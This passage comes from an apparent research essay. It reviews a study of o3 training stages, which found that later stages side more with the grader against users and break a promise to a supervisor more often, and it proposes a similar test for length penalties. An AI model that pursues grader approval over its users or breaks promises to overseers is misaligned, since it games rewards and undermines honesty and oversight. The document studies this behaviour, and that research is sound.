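To check the method, they trained models to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests. They then applied the method to four successive stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, leadership or EU law, which served as a control. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

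The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

This is evidence that beliefs about reward can affect a trained model's behavior at run time, and that reinforcement learning can strengthen the effect. Turner's argument gives little reason to expect this. However, the evidence comes from a single training run, and the effect clearly increased on only two of the four main coding tests. The method also does not distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

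Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the preferences in the prompt. Models favored the grader at both the early and the late stage, but which stage had the larger gap between grader and users depended on where the preferences appeared. When they were in the user's message, the gap grew from 56 percentage points at the early stage to 69 at the late stage. When they were in the system or developer message, the gap was larger at the early stage. Late-stage models were generally less responsive to instructions, and models sometimes recognized the stated conflict as a test. The same problems could affect comparisons of responses to a stated compute penalty before and after penalty training.

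### A proposed version for length penalties

The same design could be adapted to length penalties. What follows is a proposal, and not something that Højmark and colleagues tested.

Researchers would save the model at several stages of a run with a length penalty, then train two copies of each saved model on different documents. The first copy's documents would describe a grader that deducts points for every reasoning token and users who want thorough reasoning. The second copy's would describe a grader that ignores length and users who want short reasoning. Both copies would then solve the same problems, with no mention of length in the prompt. If penalty training had made the model track what its grader penalizes, the first copy should reason less than the second, and the difference should grow from stage to stage. It should grow less in a parallel run that rewarded only correct answers.

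Shorter responses alone would not show that a model weighs the penalty against the gain from continuing. To test that, researchers would need partial responses for which they had already measured the gain. If the model does weigh the two, believing that the grader penalizes tokens should make it much more likely to stop when it has a plausible answer and little left to check, but hardly more likely to stop halfway through a calculation that is likely to succeed. If it became equally likely to stop in both cases, it would have learned only to associate length penalties with short responses.

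If a model treats tokens as undesirable in themselves, whatever it believes about the grader, both copies would stop at the same points. A negative result on the test would therefore not rule out an internal penalty on tokens.

Response length is a further problem, and it matters more in this test than in one about coding style. Højmark and colleagues considered whether models that reason for longer have more chances to recall the documents, and concluded that this did not adequately explain their results. In the adapted test, the penalty itself would shorten the reasoning. Models from later stages might then recall the grader's preference less often and show a smaller difference, even if they had become more sensitive to it. Giving the model the same partial responses at every stage, and measuring the probability that it ends its reasoning there, would reduce this problem.
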